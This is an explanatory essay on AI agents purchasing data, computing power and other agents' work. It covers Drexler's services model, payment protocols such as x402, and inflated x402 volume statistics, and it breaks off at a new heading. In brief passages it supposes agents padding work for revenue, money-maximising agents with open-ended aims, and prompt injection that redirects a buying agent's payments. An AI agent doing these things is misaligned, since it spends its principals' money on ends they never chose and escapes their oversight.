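# AI agents as buyers of AI services: what is left of the human request when machines order from machines

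## What does it mean for AI services to run on human request?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as calling software or spending money, to carry out a task. Agents have begun to buy what they need, including data, computing power and the work of other agents, and technology companies have designed payment protocols for them. One instruction from a person can now lead to a string of purchases, some of them between machines that have no contact with that person. This bears on the hopeful idea that advanced AI systems could remain services that act when people ask for something.

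Suppose the owner of a company that makes office chairs asks an agent for a report on the Polish market by Friday, for up to $200. The agent buys a table of sales figures from a data seller, rents computing power for the analysis, and hires a translation agent to put a few dozen Polish trade articles into English. The translation agent is good with newspaper prose but unreliable on upholstery terms, so it pays a terminology service a few cents to check the technical words. The owner gets her report on Thursday. She sees only the total price and has never heard of the terminology service. That service received its order and payment from software, and neither had to mention a chair company.

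The owner is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Each delegation is a hop. The terminology check is three hops from the owner, because she delegates to her agent, her agent delegates to the translation agent, and the translation agent delegates to the terminology service. The sequence of orders that follows from her request is a request chain. An AI service is an AI system that performs a defined task for whoever orders it, with limited time and resources. One system can be both an agent and a service. The translation agent serves the agent that hired it and is also a customer of the terminology service.

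### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the hopeful idea in detail at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how laboratories actually produce AI, whereas much earlier writing had treated a superintelligent AI as a single agent with its own goals that improves itself until it far outstrips its makers. Research and development consists of separate technical tasks, such as designing a training method or searching for a better network architecture, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, which speeds up progress across the whole body of tools without any one machine rewriting itself. The end point of this process is the ability to build an AI service for practically any task, including building more services.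 Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and held that it would already amount to general intelligence, spread over a pool of services that need not behave as one agent.

In the model, agents are one kind of product among others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given the year before, Drexler (2018) said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, makes plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car fits this description, but a system that only translates text does not, even if it knows a lot about history or chemistry. The translation agent in the chair example counts as an agent because it also plans and spends. Drexler expected people to want many agents, but he doubted that anyone would gain much from a single one that modifies itself and does every job.

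The argument that AI services are safe rests on their limits. Drexler wrote that services are typically optimised to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any open-ended project: staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable. For a translator with a fixed text and a deadline, pursuing these goals wastes effort. A developer who optimises the translator for quality and cost will tend to remove them, and the harder the developer optimises, the more tightly the system focuses on the text. Drexler wrote that components of AI development systems would likewise have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument is good for tasks that end, but it is weaker for a purchasing agent that runs for months and learns its owner's tastes, because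 a large part of that agent's job is to look ahead.

### Where people enter the model

In his conclusions, Drexler expected AI to support a full range of services, including the service of developing new ones "in response to human demand". That phrase describes how services are developed, not each occasion on which one runs. Even for development, he listed other guides besides human requests, including inferred preferences and feedback from use. In the talk he used a still looser description, saying that AI systems do something that someone "supposedly wants".

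Drexler's definition does not restrict who may order a service once it exists. A service is a task performed for a client, and in software both the client and the provider can be computational processes. He expected high-level services to employ lower-level ones, so that a system would be a provider to some systems and a client of others. The terminology service with its machine customer fits this 2019 model.

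A stronger condition, called the human-request criterion here, would be that AI services act only in response to what people ask for. The hopeful picture assumes this, but the term is not Drexler's, and he commits himself to less. The assumption needs its own name because limits on each job cannot replace it. A terminology check is equally short and cheap whether the order traces back to a chair maker or to a program instructed to make as much money as possible for as long as possible. An agent can also place ten thousand small orders, each with a budget and a deadline, for a project that has neither.

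Drexler gave a reason to expect that people would keep control of the orders that matter. He argued that competition pushes firms and armies to hand machines the decisions where speed counts, such as tactical moves in a market or a battle. Strategic choices are slower and have higher stakes, and a person has time to weigh machine advice before deciding, so there is little pressure to give up control. That is plausible for the decision to start selling chairs in Poland. But the same reasoning implies that machines will make the purchases furthest down a request chain unattended, because no firm would pay someone to approve a terminology check that costs a few cents and takes half a second. The distinction between tactics and strategy does not settle whether a person still makes the larger choice after thousands of these purchases.

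### What Drexler conceded

In the 2019 report's chapter on the risks of the services model, several of Drexler's warnings concern the customers of AI services more than the services themselves. He argued that convergent instrumental goals would only hinder a bounded service, but that human organisations, or AI agents, that employ such services would naturally pursue those goals "hotly". Elsewhere he tied the goals to final aims of indefinite scope. A harmless translation service can therefore work for a buyer whose aims have no end point.

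Drexler also warned that services that are safe individually might develop unintended agent-like behaviour when coupled. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and called for further study of the conditions under which such behaviour appears. Request chains couple services in this way. If the developers of a data seller, a translation agent and a terminology service each tune their product for revenue, the three together might generate a growing volume of orders that no customer wanted, even though none of them has that growth as its goal. This example is conjecture, and Drexler described no such case.

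Drexler was blunter about agents that people build to pursue open-ended goals. He considered it possible, or even likely, that someone would build highly adaptive agents of this kind, gave money-maximisers as the example, and said that they present "particularly difficult problems". He had already told an audience in 2018 that a learning system with free access to the internet, a goal of maximising money and no checks on it could lead to some nasty scenarios. According to the report, a broad understanding of human affairs does no harm in a translation system, but the same understanding in the service of unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations "could engender enormous risks".

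These short passages don't undermine the model's main claim, that people can get the benefits of advanced AI without a free-roaming agent. But they do weaken any inference from that claim to the human-request criterion. Drexler himself noted that an autonomous system might serve no outside client, in which case its actions are better described in terms of goals than services. An agent that buys and sells on its own account comes close to this case, because it provides services to its customers but may have no client for the enterprise as a whole.

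### The model since 2023

Drexler's later writing keeps the core of the model but describes it differently. By 2023 he was arguing for what he calls open agencies, in which people state goals as prompts, several AI models propose plans, other models criticise the proposals, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen steps under schedules, budgets and accountability mechanisms. One of his everyday examples is travel planning, which ends with the bounded task of making the reservations. He still warns that any account of the threats has to include dangerous agents, whether they act autonomously or under human direction.

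In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay of June 2025, Drexler noted that "AI systems are coordinating other AI systems", and took this as a sign of a wider move toward specialised models directed by other models. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which dates from around the turn of 2026 and draws together two years of essays, compares the arrangement to a large institution. Planners propose, people choose with the help of AI advisers, and specialised systems execute bounded tasks "with defined authority and resources". He argues that no project, large or small, requires free-running agents with open-ended objectives, although he accepts that someone may develop them. Neither the *Framework* nor the essay on open agencies discusses agents that buy from other agents. In issue 441 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) presented Drexler's thinking as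 a turn away from single AI systems toward an ecology of them, and toward the institutions people need to direct it.

The criticism most relevant to request chains is that the report neglected foundation models, the broadly trained systems that companies now adapt to many different jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* raised this objection more than four years after the report. It says the report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. That has not happened. The owner's agent, the translation agent and the terminology service might all run on the same underlying model, with different instructions and different accounts. This is compatible with Drexler's later position, because open agencies are defined by roles, and one very capable model may fill several of them. But if the participants in a chain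 are copies of one model, their separation depends on who gave each copy its budget and its orders, and no longer on what each is able to do.

A second gap is about motive. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about what happens in cases where people would want agents. Shopping is one such case. The chair maker does not want to approve forty purchases, and the product appeals to her because she does not have to. A customer who finds free-running agents convenient will not give them up because someone argues that they are unnecessary.

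### Five readings of the criterion

"A human asked for this" can mean several things. In the chair example they can all be true at once, but further down a longer chain some may not be. The table separates five meanings, a division that is new here and does not come from Drexler.

| Reading | What it requires | A pass in the chair example | A fail in the chair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A person's request set the chain off. | The terminology check follows from the owner's order for a report. | The data seller's agent forecasts demand for Polish trade news and orders translations before anyone has asked for them. |
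| Authority | A person granted the permission being used. | The translation fee comes out of the $200 that the owner allowed. | Her agent charges the computing power to a company account that she opened for something else. |
| Purpose | The work serves what that person wanted. | The translated articles are about office chairs in Poland. | The translation agent, which earns by the word, sends back a year's worth of news about garden furniture. |
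| Dependence | The work would cease without human demand. | When people stop wanting reports and translations, orders for terminology checks dry up. | The translation agent earns enough from other machines to go on ordering checks after its last human customer has left. |
| Answerability | An identifiable person or firm answers for the work and can stop it. | A named company runs the translation agent, refunds bad work and can switch the agent off. | The terminology service runs under an account that nobody can match to an owner, and nobody knows how to halt it. |

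In ordinary cases, a purchase can satisfy one reading and fail another. If the owner's agent spends $15 over the limit on better figures that she would gladly have paid for, the purchase serves her purpose but exceeds the agent's authority. If the padded translation stays within the agreed fee, it is authorized but doesn't serve the purpose of the request.

Origin is the easiest to satisfy, though how easy depends on what counts as a request. The data seller's agent ordered translations on a forecast, without a customer for them, but somebody had installed that agent and told it to run a profitable data business. If that instruction counts as a request, the forecast order has a human origin. So does everything a money-maximiser does after its owner switches it on, which means that origin excludes almost nothing on this loose version. A strict version, which requires a human request for the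 particular piece of work, would rule out arrangements that nobody finds alarming, such as a monthly report that the owner ordered once and has since stopped thinking about.

The money-maximiser also fits other readings surprisingly well, since a person who wanted money supplied its funds and allowed it to trade. The remaining questions are whether it would keep trading if human customers disappeared, and whether anyone can be held to account for it and can shut it down. Drexler's more recent terms, such as budgets, defined authority and accountability, mostly concern authority and answerability, while his 2019 phrase about human demand is closer to origin and dependence. He has announced no change of position on this point, and the shift may be only one of emphasis.

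Dependence is the only one of the five that nobody can check by looking at a single order. The terminology service's order form would look the same in an economy that exists to supply people and in the "production web" scenario, where automated companies come to supply mainly one another. Answerability is a fact about each participant, and it can hold even where no one made a request. A company can answer for an agent that acts entirely on its own forecasts, much as an employer answers for a buyer who overstocks the warehouse. But the chair maker may have made a genuine request three days ago and still find no one to complain to if the terminology service gets a fire-safety term wrong.

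## How does one AI agent buy a service from another?

Before the chair maker's agent can hire a translator, it has to find one and learn the price, and the payment has to fit within what the owner allowed. Then the agent has to pay and keep a record that connects the payment to the job. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, call these stages discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. They found that existing systems give partial guarantees at single stages, so a purchase can pass every check and still go wrong.

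### Finding a seller

Agents communicate with outside software through protocols, which are shared rules for formatting messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools. A tool's operator runs a server that lists what the tool does and which inputs it needs. The agent picks a tool, sends the inputs and gets a result. The data seller in the chair example could offer its sales figures this way, with the country and the product as inputs.

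The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. The task may take a while, and the agents may exchange several messages about it. Agents find one another through published "agent cards", files in a standard format that describe what an agent can do and how to send it work. According to Zhang and colleagues, such descriptions may also include prices or payment terms, and buyers can fetch them from the seller's web address or through a registry. The translation agent's card might offer Polish-to-English translation at $1 an article.

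A buyer can learn little about how a service is carried out from whether it uses MCP or A2A. A tool called "translate" may run a fixed program or pass the request to an agent that hires three others, and the buyer sees the same entry in the list. A call to what looks like a simple tool can therefore start a chain of requests.

Both protocols can carry payment messages. The *x402 Specification v2*, which defines a payment protocol, lists MCP and A2A as ways to carry them, alongside ordinary web requests. It also describes a directory called the Bazaar, where an agent can search for paid services. Each entry gives the service's address, the price, the currency and the wallet to pay. Other directories add information about identity. The company Skyfire links listed services to verified credentials of the agents behind them, which it calls Know Your Agent. Some researchers would instead rank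 sellers by the payments they have received, treating each payment as an endorsement and giving more weight to payments that are recent or come from reputable buyers.

An agent card is the seller's own description of itself. A fraudster could copy the translation agent's card, change the payment address and host the copy on a web domain with one letter changed. The owner's agent would then make a valid payment to the wrong party. Zhang and colleagues compare this to phishing. They also point out that agents choose sellers because their services are reachable and compatible, and that checks on licences or sanctions rarely happen before the agent commits to paying.

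Aldridge (2026) observes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but none for allocating scarce resources. If fifty agents want the same hour on the same graphics processor, the seller decides who gets it by whatever rule it uses.

### Permission to spend

At the authorisation stage, software compares a proposed payment with the limits somebody has set. The owner's $200 limit can be enforced in several places. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can restrict which operations the agent may perform. A token allowance lets the agent transfer up to a fixed amount. A programmable wallet can check each payment against more rules, such as a limit on total spending or on the number of payments per hour. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent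 may buy.

x402 leaves all this to the buyer. Its specification puts budget management on the buyer's side out of scope, so the translation agent has no way of telling from the payment whether the owner allowed $200 or $2,000, or whether anybody set a limit at all. It can only find out whether the wallet holds enough money for this one purchase.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the main weakness at this stage is that the checks apply to each payment separately. An agent with a limit of $20 per payment and no overall limit can spend $400 in twenty valid payments. Some wallets in their overview track cumulative spending, so this gap has a known remedy. An agent that has been misled is harder to deal with. If hidden instructions on a web page redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, the payments that follow may stay within every limit on amount and frequency. The wallet compares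 numbers and addresses but cannot check whether the owner still wants a market report.

### One payment under x402

When a web server answers a request, it sends a number for the outcome, such as 404 for a page that does not exist. According to a Visa article on agent payments, engineers reserved 402 for "Payment Required" in 1997, expecting that people would soon pay for pages as routinely as they loaded them. That didn't happen, and the number had little use for almost three decades. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402, a payment protocol built on that number, and launched it in May 2025. The Linux Foundation now oversees the protocol.

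Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the sequence. Applied to a single article in the chair example, it runs as follows:

1. The owner's agent sends a web request to the translation agent, asking for an English version of the article.
2. The translation agent's server replies with code 402 and its terms: $1, the digital currency and blockchain it accepts, the wallet to pay, and a time limit.
3. The owner's agent signs a payment authorisation with the key to its wallet.
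4. It sends the same request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation, usually with the help of a facilitator, an outside service that handles the blockchain for the seller.
6. If the authorisation is valid, the server carries out the translation.
7. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
8. The server sends the translation, along with the details of the settled payment.

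In the standard sequence, the buying agent's second request carries something like a signed cheque, and no money has moved yet. The seller can cash the cheque once the work is done and before handing it over. The translation agent therefore risks finishing the article and then finding that the buyer's wallet has been emptied in the meantime. After settlement, the risk passes to the buyer, who has paid and depends on the server to send the text.

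The authorisation specifies the payer's wallet, the recipient's wallet, the amount and the period in which it is valid. It also includes a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. According to the *x402 Specification v2*, the facilitator makes six checks. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough, that the amount covers the price, that the authorisation is currently valid and that the details match the seller's terms, then simulates the transfer to check that it would succeed. In the specification's example, the buyer has 60 seconds to complete a payment of one cent. That suits a data lookup or a short article, but an overnight translation job would need another arrangement, such as payment in instalments.

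Payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the US dollar, though Coinbase notes that sellers can accept other tokens. The facilitator does not hold the funds, and the buyer needs only a wallet, not an account with the seller, according to Cloudflare's documentation. x402's second version added reusable sessions tied to a wallet, so a seller can recognise a returning customer by its wallet address without needing to know whose it is.

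This arrangement depends heavily on the facilitator, which can make mistakes in carrying out even a sound protocol. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that academics tested 15 major facilitators and found 49 violations of the security rules for the payment flow, along with 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The resulting attacks included getting services for free and stealing assets. The researchers told the operators privately, and some of the problems have since been fixed.

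### Payments of a fraction of a cent

Card payments typically include a fixed fee as well as a percentage. If the fixed fee is 30 cents, it is less than 1% of the price of a $36 translation job but more than seven times the price of a 4-cent terminology check. If the terminology service charged a tenth of a cent per word and took a separate card payment for each word, the fee would be 300 times the price of the word. Visa says that fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic and that the web turned to advertising instead. Its article gives the average agent payment as a fraction of a cent, but the totals it gives imply averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for a newer protocol, which are still too small to justify a 30-cent fee.

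Newer blockchains have cut the network fee for a transfer to fractions of a cent. This helps with a payment of 14 cents, but much less with a payment of a tenth of a cent, where the fee can be as large as the price. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to spread one fee over many purchases.

The buyer first puts a deposit into escrow in a smart contract on the blockchain. It then attaches a signed voucher to each request for the total owed so far. If the translation agent deposits $5 for the terminology service, its voucher for the first word is worth $0.001, the second $0.002, and the fortieth $0.04. The terminology service can discard older vouchers because the newest covers them all. It checks each signature on its own computer, without consulting the blockchain, and answers at once. When the total reaches $3, it can redeem the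 latest voucher and settle 3,000 purchases in one blockchain transaction. The unused $2 still belongs to the translation agent.

Batching also suits services whose cost is unknown in advance, such as computing time. According to the x402 documentation, the buyer signs for a maximum per request and the seller charges for actual use. The signature protects the buyer from being charged more than the maximum, but the buyer still relies on the seller to measure use accurately below that limit.

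Other companies have similar designs. Circle, which issues USDC, collects payment authorisations in a system called Gateway, works out the net amount each party owes and settles in bulk. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposed a version in which buyer and seller confirm the obligation immediately and settle later, either in stablecoins or by conventional means that don't involve a blockchain.

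All of these designs let the seller deliver before it has the money, and they change what outsiders can see. The blockchain would record each separate transfer publicly, but with batching it shows only a deposit and a later lump sum. The record of who bought which word stays in the two parties' files. The translation agent would probably use one deposit for all its customers, so the $3 would include the chair maker's 4 cents without showing them separately.

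### Two newer systems

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) dates from mid-March 2026. The payments company Stripe built it with Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments, and Visa contributed. As in x402, the buyer has to pay before the seller grants access, and the payment is part of the exchange of web messages. Visa describes MPP as a two-party design, whereas x402 sellers usually use a facilitator. A more practical difference is that MPP handles conventional currencies as well as stablecoins, and Visa has written a specification that lets agents pay with cards through it. Cards will still be a poor way to buy a single word, but the owner's agent could use the same protocol for the $60 table of sales figures and the small purchases. The x402 specification also leaves room for conventional currencies, so the two protocols may end up more similar than their origins suggest.

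Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines on June 10, 2026. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gave the example of an agent getting data from a website piece by piece. Mastercard's existing system, Agent Pay, runs on its card network. Zhang and colleagues considered Agent Pay ill-suited to frequent small payments because every purchase needs its own authorisation. The newer service separates permission from settlement, much as x402 batching does.

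Mastercard's *Powering machine commerce with trust* gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The shop's agent finds suppliers for pictures, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves a spending limit, which a smart contract records. The agent pays with vouchers, which the suppliers collect and submit for payment in the currency they prefer. Mastercard guarantees the settlement. According to Blockhead (2026), Mastercard records the agents' permissions on the public blockchains Polygon, Solana and Base, so that several parties can check whether an agent is within its limits without relying on one company's records.

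Mastercard demonstrated the system at a Cloudflare conference. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Hype gave an agent a sample assignment, a campaign for a new protein bar, and approved a budget. The agent bought social media research from the company AIsa and eight campaign images through Cloudflare's AI Gateway, making nine payments to the two sellers through x402. Each seller replied with code 402, checked a signed voucher and delivered. According to etailment's *Mastercard* (2026), the agent had no customer account with either seller, and all nine payments stayed within the budget.

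The demonstration is good evidence that a person can approve one budget and leave the individual payments to software. It is weaker evidence about trade between strangers, because AIsa and Cloudflare were both partners in the pilot. It also covered only purchases that the agent made directly. Mastercard (2026) describes "one human‑initiated request" turning into a chain of transactions, but in its example a florist's agent buys a domain name, hosting and images directly from each seller. The chair maker's terminology check differs because her supplier orders it from a supplier of its own. Neither the florist example nor the protein bar example includes an order of that kind.

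In October 2026 Mastercard opened early access for developers, though The Block describes the project as a pilot that is not yet on sale. A later pilot in Singapore, with the payment company Antom, tested whether a business could control what its agent bought. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, merchants can identify the business an agent is acting for. With plain x402, by contrast, the seller may see only a wallet.

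| System | Who settles | In what money | What the seller learns about the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402, one payment at a time | A facilitator or the seller submits each transfer to a blockchain | Mostly USDC | A wallet address |
| x402 with batching | The seller redeems vouchers against the buyer's deposit | Tokens such as USDC | A wallet address and a running total |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Depends on the method: Tempo for stablecoins, or a card network | Stablecoins or conventional currency | Depends on the method of payment |
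| Agent Pay for Machines (pilot) | Mastercard and its partners, with a guarantee to the seller | Stablecoins or conventional currency | The agent's credentials and the business it acts for |

### The market report with prices

Suppose the purchases for the chair maker's report cost the following. The prices are invented, but these systems can handle payments of this kind. All sellers beyond her own agent use plain x402.

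| Hop | Order | Price | What the seller knows about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner gives her agent the task | Up to $200 | Her account, her company, the purpose and the deadline |
| 2 | Her agent buys sales figures | $60 | A wallet address, and that someone is interested in Polish office furniture |
| 2 | Her agent rents computing power | $9 | A wallet address and the size of the job |
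| 2 | Her agent hires the translation agent | $36, for 36 articles | A wallet address and the articles, from which it could guess her trade |
| 3 | The translation agent orders a terminology check | 4 cents, for 40 words | Nothing. It has the translation agent's address and a list of upholstery terms |

Her agent spends $105, well within the limit. The 4 cents are not added to that sum because the translation agent pays them out of its $36, as in an ordinary subcontract. The owner's limit applies to her agent's spending but not to what the translation agent does with its earnings. If the translation agent had spent $10 on needless checks, the company that runs it would have lost that money.

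Even the wallet address at the second hop may not be hers. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers might pay from a shared wallet, and then the data seller would see one large buyer with broad interests. The seller also can't assume that a person made the original request. According to Cloudflare, the client in x402 may be an app that somebody is using, an AI agent or any other program. Each can send the same request with the same kind of signature.

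Mastercard's system would help at the second hop, where the data seller could learn that it is dealing with an agent of a particular chair company. But at the third hop the buyer is acting for the translation company, so the terminology service would get only that company's name unless somebody passed more information along. The core x402 format has no field for a reference to the original request, but it lets buyers add information to a payment through optional extensions, so the translation agent could in principle include one. The translation company also has a commercial reason to leave it out, since it may not want its suppliers to know who its customers are.

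Payment records can also reveal too much. On a public blockchain, anyone who can match addresses to names can see who paid whom and when. A competitor who knew the chair maker's wallet would notice payments to a Polish data seller and might correctly guess why. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an unresolved trade-off in current systems, because the records that would help an auditor also help a rival.

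### Payment without delivery

In the last of the four stages, accounting, the buyer matches payments to jobs and results. A settled x402 payment leaves solid evidence on the blockchain that one wallet sent a certain amount to another, but no evidence there of what the seller did in return or of the agent's reasoning for ordering it. If anyone keeps that information, it is in the logs of the companies involved.

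The gap begins at the execution stage. Payment systems treat a successful transfer as the end of the purchase, and the buying agent's program may then move on to its next step. If the translation agent takes payment for 36 articles and returns five empty files, the blockchain still shows 36 successful payments. A buying agent that notices the problem may request the missing articles again. The random number in the old authorisation stops the seller from cashing it twice, but the buying agent can still sign a new one and pay twice for the same article.

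Researchers have proposed ways to tie payment to service. A402, a design that Zhang and colleagues discuss, uses a signature that stays incomplete until the seller releases a secret, and the secret depends on the service having run, so the seller cannot collect the money without running it. This is an improvement for computing power, where the buyer mainly wants a program to run. For a translation it solves the easier half of the problem, because a program can run from start to finish and still produce bad English. Insurance schemes instead compensate buyers after a dispute, which requires somebody to judge the work. If the judge is another paid agent, the purchase involves one more agent whose work also has to be judged.

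Small payments offer some protection, because an agent that buys one article at a time can stop after the first bad one and lose only a dollar. This works when the buyer can recognise poor work. The owner's agent might catch an empty file or a garbled paragraph. But it hired a translator because it needed help with the Polish articles, so it would probably miss a wrong technical term in a fluent sentence.

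Customers who pay by card can ask for their money back through a chargeback. But the time limits and evidence rules for chargebacks are designed for purchases made at human speed with one identifiable order, and Visa concedes that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong in a chain of agents paying other agents. Mastercard's settlement guarantee does not solve this problem, because it covers payment to sellers but not the quality of what they sell.

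Suppose the terminology service confuses two Polish terms for grades of fire-resistant foam. It has still answered the request and earned its tenth of a cent. The translation agent delivers a readable article and earns its dollar, and the owner's agent completes the report under budget. Every payment record is correct. If the chair maker orders the wrong foam because of the error, a full refund from the terminology service would be a tenth of a cent.

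## What do AI agents buy today, and how much?

Most of what is known about spending by AI agents comes from x402, because its payments settle on public blockchains where outsiders can count them. Card purchases leave no public record. The Machine Payments Protocol settles partly on a blockchain, but it is still small. Visa reports about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 payments in the protocol's first few weeks, in spring 2026. Even for x402, published totals for a single month of 2026 range from $1.2 million to $2.6 billion.

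### The published totals

Visa's study with Artemis, a blockchain data firm, reports $15.0 million in payments from x402's launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026. This total excludes payments that Artemis identified as tests or as wash trading, which is trading with oneself to inflate activity. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later adjusted total of $19 million from the same partners and adds that roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90% of the spending.

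Artemis also has a monthly series, in which adjusted volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. The number of payments peaked at 4.85 million in December. That is hard to reconcile with Visa's figure of 109.6 million payments, because twelve months at the December peak would total only 58 million. Visa's figure probably includes payments that the monthly series filters out.

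The protocol's own website showed far more activity. Particle News' *Coinbase's x402 Tops 100 Million Transactions on Base* cited its figure of 72.41 million payments in 30 days, around June 2026, and Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, gave a similar figure at the end of July. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted only 25.3 million payments between January and late June on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. In their data, only November 2025 comes close to the website's figure, with 64.3 million payments, so the website may have been showing old numbers. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* compares the website's 30-day total of $24 million with the $3 million visible on the blockchains over the same period, and with the $1.6 million left after an Artemis analyst removed the wash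 trades.

New cumulative counts appeared in the autumn of 2026. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the company TRM Labs, found 198.9 million payments on three blockchains by early September. In mid-October its competitor Chainalysis published a count of 138.5 million on Base by the end of September, reported in Ishtiaque's *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) adds a total of more than 165 million for all blockchains. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by 23 June, so the Base figure implies almost no activity over the summer. But Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found 9.7 million payments of the same form on Base in August alone. The firms are evidently counting different things. The crypto trading firm Keyrock also had a higher dollar total in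 April than TRM Labs had in September, according to ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents*.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 without identified tests and wash trades |
| Artemis, in CryptoSlate | May 2026 | 2.89 million | $1.19 million | x402 after Artemis's adjustment |
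| x402 website, in Particle News | 30 days, around June 2026 | 72.4 million | $24.2 million | The protocol's own tally |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Known x402 facilitators on Base, unscreened |
| Hodge | May 2025 to early September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Known x402 facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon, unscreened |
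| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | Launch to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | x402 on all blockchains |
| Keyrock, in ForkLog | May 2025 to April 2026 | Over 176 million | Over $73 million | Blockchain payments that Keyrock attributes to AI agents |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Every signed USDC transfer on five blockchains |

### What counts as an x402 payment

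Part of the spread has a technical cause. The web messages that identify a payment as an x402 purchase never reach the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the blockchain shows only a USDC transfer with a signed authorisation, and that other businesses use the same kind of transfer, so a count of all such transfers is an upper limit on x402 purchases. Bitquery's $2.59 billion is such a count. About 88% of that money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

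Ling and colleagues showed how much depends on the rule by applying several of them to the same 280 days on Base:

| Counting rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from an address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed payment | $772 million |
| Signed payments that a known x402 facilitator relayed | $44.1 million |
| Of these, payments to a service in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory | $13.3 million |
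| Of these, payments with no visible link between buyer and seller | $188,000 |

The $188,000 is a minimum, because real services may also operate outside the directory. Ling and colleagues put the maximum at $20.3 million by counting everything that the blockchain does not prove to be fictitious. The value of purchases between independent parties lies between these amounts, and blockchain records can't narrow the range.

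### The PING token and payments in circles

x402 had hardly any traffic until October 2025, when a memecoin named PING appeared. A memecoin is a joke token that people buy mainly to speculate, and anyone who wanted newly issued PING had to send a small x402 payment for it. On 25 October, by Ling and colleagues' measure, the daily count jumped by about 1.5 million. Dune, another data company, put x402 volume at its peak that month at over $800,000 a day. People presumably wanted these tokens, so the demand was human enough, but it was demand for a gamble and says little about agents buying data or computing power.

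A larger jump followed on 13 November, when three wallets began paying themselves, with no customers involved. They did so about 27 million times and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November. These payments make up a fifth of all the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base.

Other operators send money around a loop. In the largest case, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a collecting address belonging to a service named lnpay. Of the $415,765 it received, 98% went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud, since a platform that holds its customers' money could leave a similar trail when it settles its internal accounts. They class 21.2% of payments as fictitious and 63.8% as internal to a linked group of wallets. The remaining 15.0% went to a recipient outside any group they could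 identify. Even so, Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset labels each settlement as commerce between businesses, with high confidence.

Artemis got a comparable result with its own filter, which classed an average of 64% of payments as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Artemis keeps the filter's rules secret to stop people from designing around them, so outsiders can't check them.

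Inflating the count is cheap because facilitators usually pay the blockchain's fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. It can also be rewarding, because public rankings order services by number of payments and some tokens attract buyers through stories about x402's growth. When the largest facilitator introduced a charge on 1 January 2026, the daily count fell by about 684,000, although some of the looping wallets shut down in the same weeks.

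A single buyer can cause what looks like a general rise in agent payments. Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* (2026) reported 672,800 payments on Base on 10 June and noted that a hotel-booking service for agents had just launched. Ling and colleagues traced the jump, which began on 9 June, to one wallet paying one recipient. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that bought from the same address about three times a second for 52 days, from mid-July to early September. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent circulated between a few hundred payers and a few dozen recipients. These two flows make up 83% of what Bitquery classes as agent payments. Without them, about 2.2 million payments a month remain. Bitquery's summary values agent payments on both blockchains at $57,000, but according to its own list of addresses, the one-cent payments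 on Polygon alone add up to that much.

### Scripts and agents

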